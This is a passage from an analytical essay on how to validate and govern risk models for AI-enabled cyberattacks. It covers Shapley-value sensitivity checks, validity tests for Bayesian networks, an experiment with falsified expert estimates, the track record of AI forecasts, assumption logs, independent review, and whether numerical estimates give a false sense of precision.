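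Murray and colleagues use one of their risk models to predict that once AI models can complete all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that combine theft with encryption. Outsiders could check this prediction, because the researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If the increase does not appear, the researchers will have reason to revise the estimate, although better defences could also explain its absence.

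### Checks that do not need outcomes

Other checks can find weaknesses inside a risk model. Sensitivity analysis, for example, can show that an error in one parameter would have little effect on the total risk estimate, or that the estimate is too unstable to report as a single figure.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of the parameters stays stable when different experts supply the estimates. Analysts can rank the parameters by Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. To calculate these values, they introduce the input changes one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effect of each.

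In the earlier invented example, AI raised the number of attacks from 20 to 30 a year and their chance of success from 4% to 10.8%, with a loss of $50 million per success. Expected harm rose by $122 million a year. The increase in attacks adds $20 million if it is counted before the increase in the chance of success and $54 million if it is counted after, so its Shapley value is the average, $37 million. The chance of success accounts for the other $85 million.

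Suppose a second expert thinks that AI would raise the number of attacks to 60 but the chance of success only to 5%. The total is $150 million, close to the earlier $162 million, but the number of attacks now accounts for $90 million of the increase and the chance of success for $20 million. A developer that looked only at the totals would miss this disagreement about what AI changes. It would be more reassuring if the experts ranked the factors in the same order, but the model could still be wrong because they might all share a mistake.

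Jackson and colleagues propose a broader set of tests for Bayesian networks, adapted from five of the seven validity tests that Pitchforth and Mengersen described in 2013. They don't think it is enough to check how well a network fits the data or whether experts broadly agree with it.

| Test | Question about a cyber risk model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological validity | Does its structure match the known stages of an attack? | New kinds of attack may have different stages |
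| Face validity | Do specialists think it measures what it is meant to measure? | Specialists may share the same mistake |
| Content validity | Does it include every important variable, such as social engineering? | Nobody can list a variable that nobody has thought of |
| Concurrent validity | Do its results agree with other measures of risk, such as red-team findings? | Both may depend on the same flawed test |
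| Predictive validity | Does it predict later incidents from earlier data? | Serious incidents are rare |

Only the last test compares the network with later events. Jackson and colleagues suggest using the two AI-assisted campaigns that Anthropic investigated in 2025, the thefts from 17 organisations and the Chinese spying operation. But anyone who builds a network now knows about these campaigns and may design it to fit them. A single event is also weak evidence about a probability. If one network had given such a campaign a 20% chance and another had given it 40%, seeing one happen would only double the odds favouring the second network over the first.

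### Can a reviewer spot a wrong number?

Murray and colleagues also tested their review process by giving a cybersecurity specialist twelve estimates, three of them falsified. The specialist objected to all three, and the team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk.

The result is weaker than three out of three suggests, because the specialist knew to look for errors and two of his objections were mild. When the researchers raised the estimated chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, he replied only that the estimates "feel a little high, too". He objected most clearly to the largest change, which lowered the estimated chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%.

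Murray and colleagues do not report what the reviewer thought of the nine genuine estimates. If he thought most of those were too high as well, his objections would not show that he could tell false figures from real ones. Even if he objected to none of them, catching all three errors is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37%. The experiment also shows only that his views were closer to the researchers' original figures than to the false ones, and he and the researchers could have been wrong in the same way.

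### What the record of AI forecasts shows

Experts supply many of the numbers in a risk model, so their past accuracy is relevant. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

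| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time | It did so in April |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | It had solved hundreds of them by October 2026 |
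| Todd | AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September |
| AI company leaders | Various advances would come within six months | They typically took six to 18 months |

These misses are not independent. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. A forecaster who misjudged that one question would have been too low on nearly every test. Three of the five outcomes fell inside the ranges Todd gave with the formal forecasts, and the other two were well above them.

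Some forecasters instead overestimated how fast AI would improve. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Analysts therefore can't correct every forecast by assuming that AI will improve faster than the forecaster expects.

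Errors in predicting what AI can do also don't necessarily lead to similar errors in predicting the harm it causes. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, even though they underestimated AI's abilities. In biology, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. To predict harm, an expert also has to understand attackers' motives, practical obstacles and how defenders will respond.

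Murray and colleagues ask experts what would happen if an AI model could complete a certain task, so an expert can be wrong about when a model will be able to do so and still give a good answer. But faster progress makes the questions obsolete sooner, as the results on Cybench show.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to test whether people's accuracy on short-term questions is linked to their forecasts of long-term catastrophe. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament had 169 participants, a mix of specialists and superforecasters. On questions resolved by mid-2025, both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. Even a clear link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts would show only what the most accurate short-term forecasters believe about catastrophes, not whether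 they are right.

### Keeping track of assumptions

An estimate that was reasonable when experts made it can become wrong without anyone noticing. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted analysts to keep a log that lists the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the analysts are. They considered this more manageable than validating a whole model. A log for Murray and colleagues' ransomware model might include these entries, with invented triggers for a review:

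| Assumption | Basis | Event that should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Each group makes about 200 attempts a year | Mainly the time an attack takes | Threat intelligence shows groups attacking much more often |
| The AI model fails at tasks harder than the benchmark's hardest | A condition in the question to experts | New models complete harder tasks |
| Attackers have unrestricted access to the AI | A simplification | Usage logs show that safeguards block most attempts |
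| Defences do not improve | A simplification | Many companies adopt AI that finds and fixes software flaws |

Workshop participants did not agree on how often analysts should update their models. They generally preferred to update them after specific events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a central assumption. A fixed schedule alone could be too slow when AI is changing quickly, and could waste effort when little has changed. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI partly to rapid technological change, so some assumptions may fail before the next scheduled review.

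A log can't include an assumption that nobody has recognised. It also works only if the people who maintain it receive the relevant information. Attack reports may be public, but the usage records that show how criminals use an AI model usually belong to its developer.

### Who should build the models, and who should check them?

The developer knows most about its AI model, but it also benefits from a low risk estimate. Some workshop participants thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should challenge and extend them with independent information. They warned against letting an organisation audit work on which it had advised the developer. Jackson and colleagues also raise the possibility of assigning evaluators at random, so that developers can't choose sympathetic ones.

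*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance for banks, which called for independent validation of every model that informs a material business decision. Reviewers were to assess whether the model made sense, compare its results with outcomes and monitor it over time. Reviewers of AI risk models can also assess whether a model makes sense and monitor it, but for catastrophic risks they have almost no outcomes to compare with its results.

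An independent review helps less if it relies on the developer's evidence. An auditor who recalculates the risk from the developer's test scores may find arithmetic mistakes, but not a test that failed to bring out the AI model's full ability. To find such a test, the auditor would have to run separate tests or consult different experts.

Secrecy also limits what reviewers can find. Workshop participants favoured publishing general findings but sharing detailed scenarios and parameters, which attackers could use, only with trusted technical bodies. The public could then judge a risk model's general reasoning but not its numbers. Companies may also leave out an alarming scenario if disclosing it before a defence exists could expose them to lawsuits or damage their reputation. Legal protection for good-faith disclosures would reduce the incentive to leave it out. Another remedy is a neutral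 body that collects reports. NASA runs one for aviation, which was set up because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators.

Participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares independently developed models and summarises their results. The panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments, and Jackson and colleagues say it has historically understated the pace of climate change. An equivalent for AI would face pressure from companies and governments that want their systems to look safe.

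### Do numbers give a false impression of precision?

Many people object to numerical risk estimates because the numbers look more exact than the evidence behind them. Participants in the workshop doubted that current data justified very detailed models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may create "a false sense of accuracy". An estimate of 0.5% a year may depend on a long series of guesses, but a manager can compare it with a 1% threshold and conclude that the risk is definitely acceptable.

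Risk estimates also depend on value judgements that may not be visible in the final number. Whoever calculates one must first decide whether to count deaths or dollars, and whether a thousand small frauds matter as much as one disaster with the same total cost. Jackson and colleagues call the choice of an intolerable level "a societal, not statistical, challenge". They add that most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks did not choose the risk and have little ability to influence it.

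Supporters of numbers reply that words hide the same uncertainty and judgements. If a threshold refers to "meaningful" help for attackers, someone still has to decide how much help is meaningful, and other people cannot see what amount that person chose. Jackson and colleagues warn that such words can change in meaning as AI improves.

Forecasts in vague words are also hard to score. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a high average over many forecasts is a sign of poor judgement. A forecast of "likely" can't be scored until someone translates it into a number. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about predictions of harm. If a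 model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, its builders know they need to review it, but a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to prove wrong.

This reply works best for events that happen often and forecasts that are narrow enough to be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues' own ransomware estimate for the AI of October 2025 has a 90% range from about a twelfth of the baseline to 17 times it. A range this wide is almost as hard to refute as the word "significant", although it does show how little the researchers know.

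Scoring is even less useful for catastrophes. If no epidemic occurs in a given year, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. The difference is negligible, yet the first forecaster expects ten times as many epidemics as the second.

Numbers make value judgements easier to challenge if the developer publishes them with their ranges and assumptions. A percentage published without these is still open to the original objection. With them, people can argue about whether a 1% yearly risk is too high, or whether missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Nobody can yet show that an estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe is correct, so the best argument for giving one is that other people can see how the analysts reached it and dispute each step.
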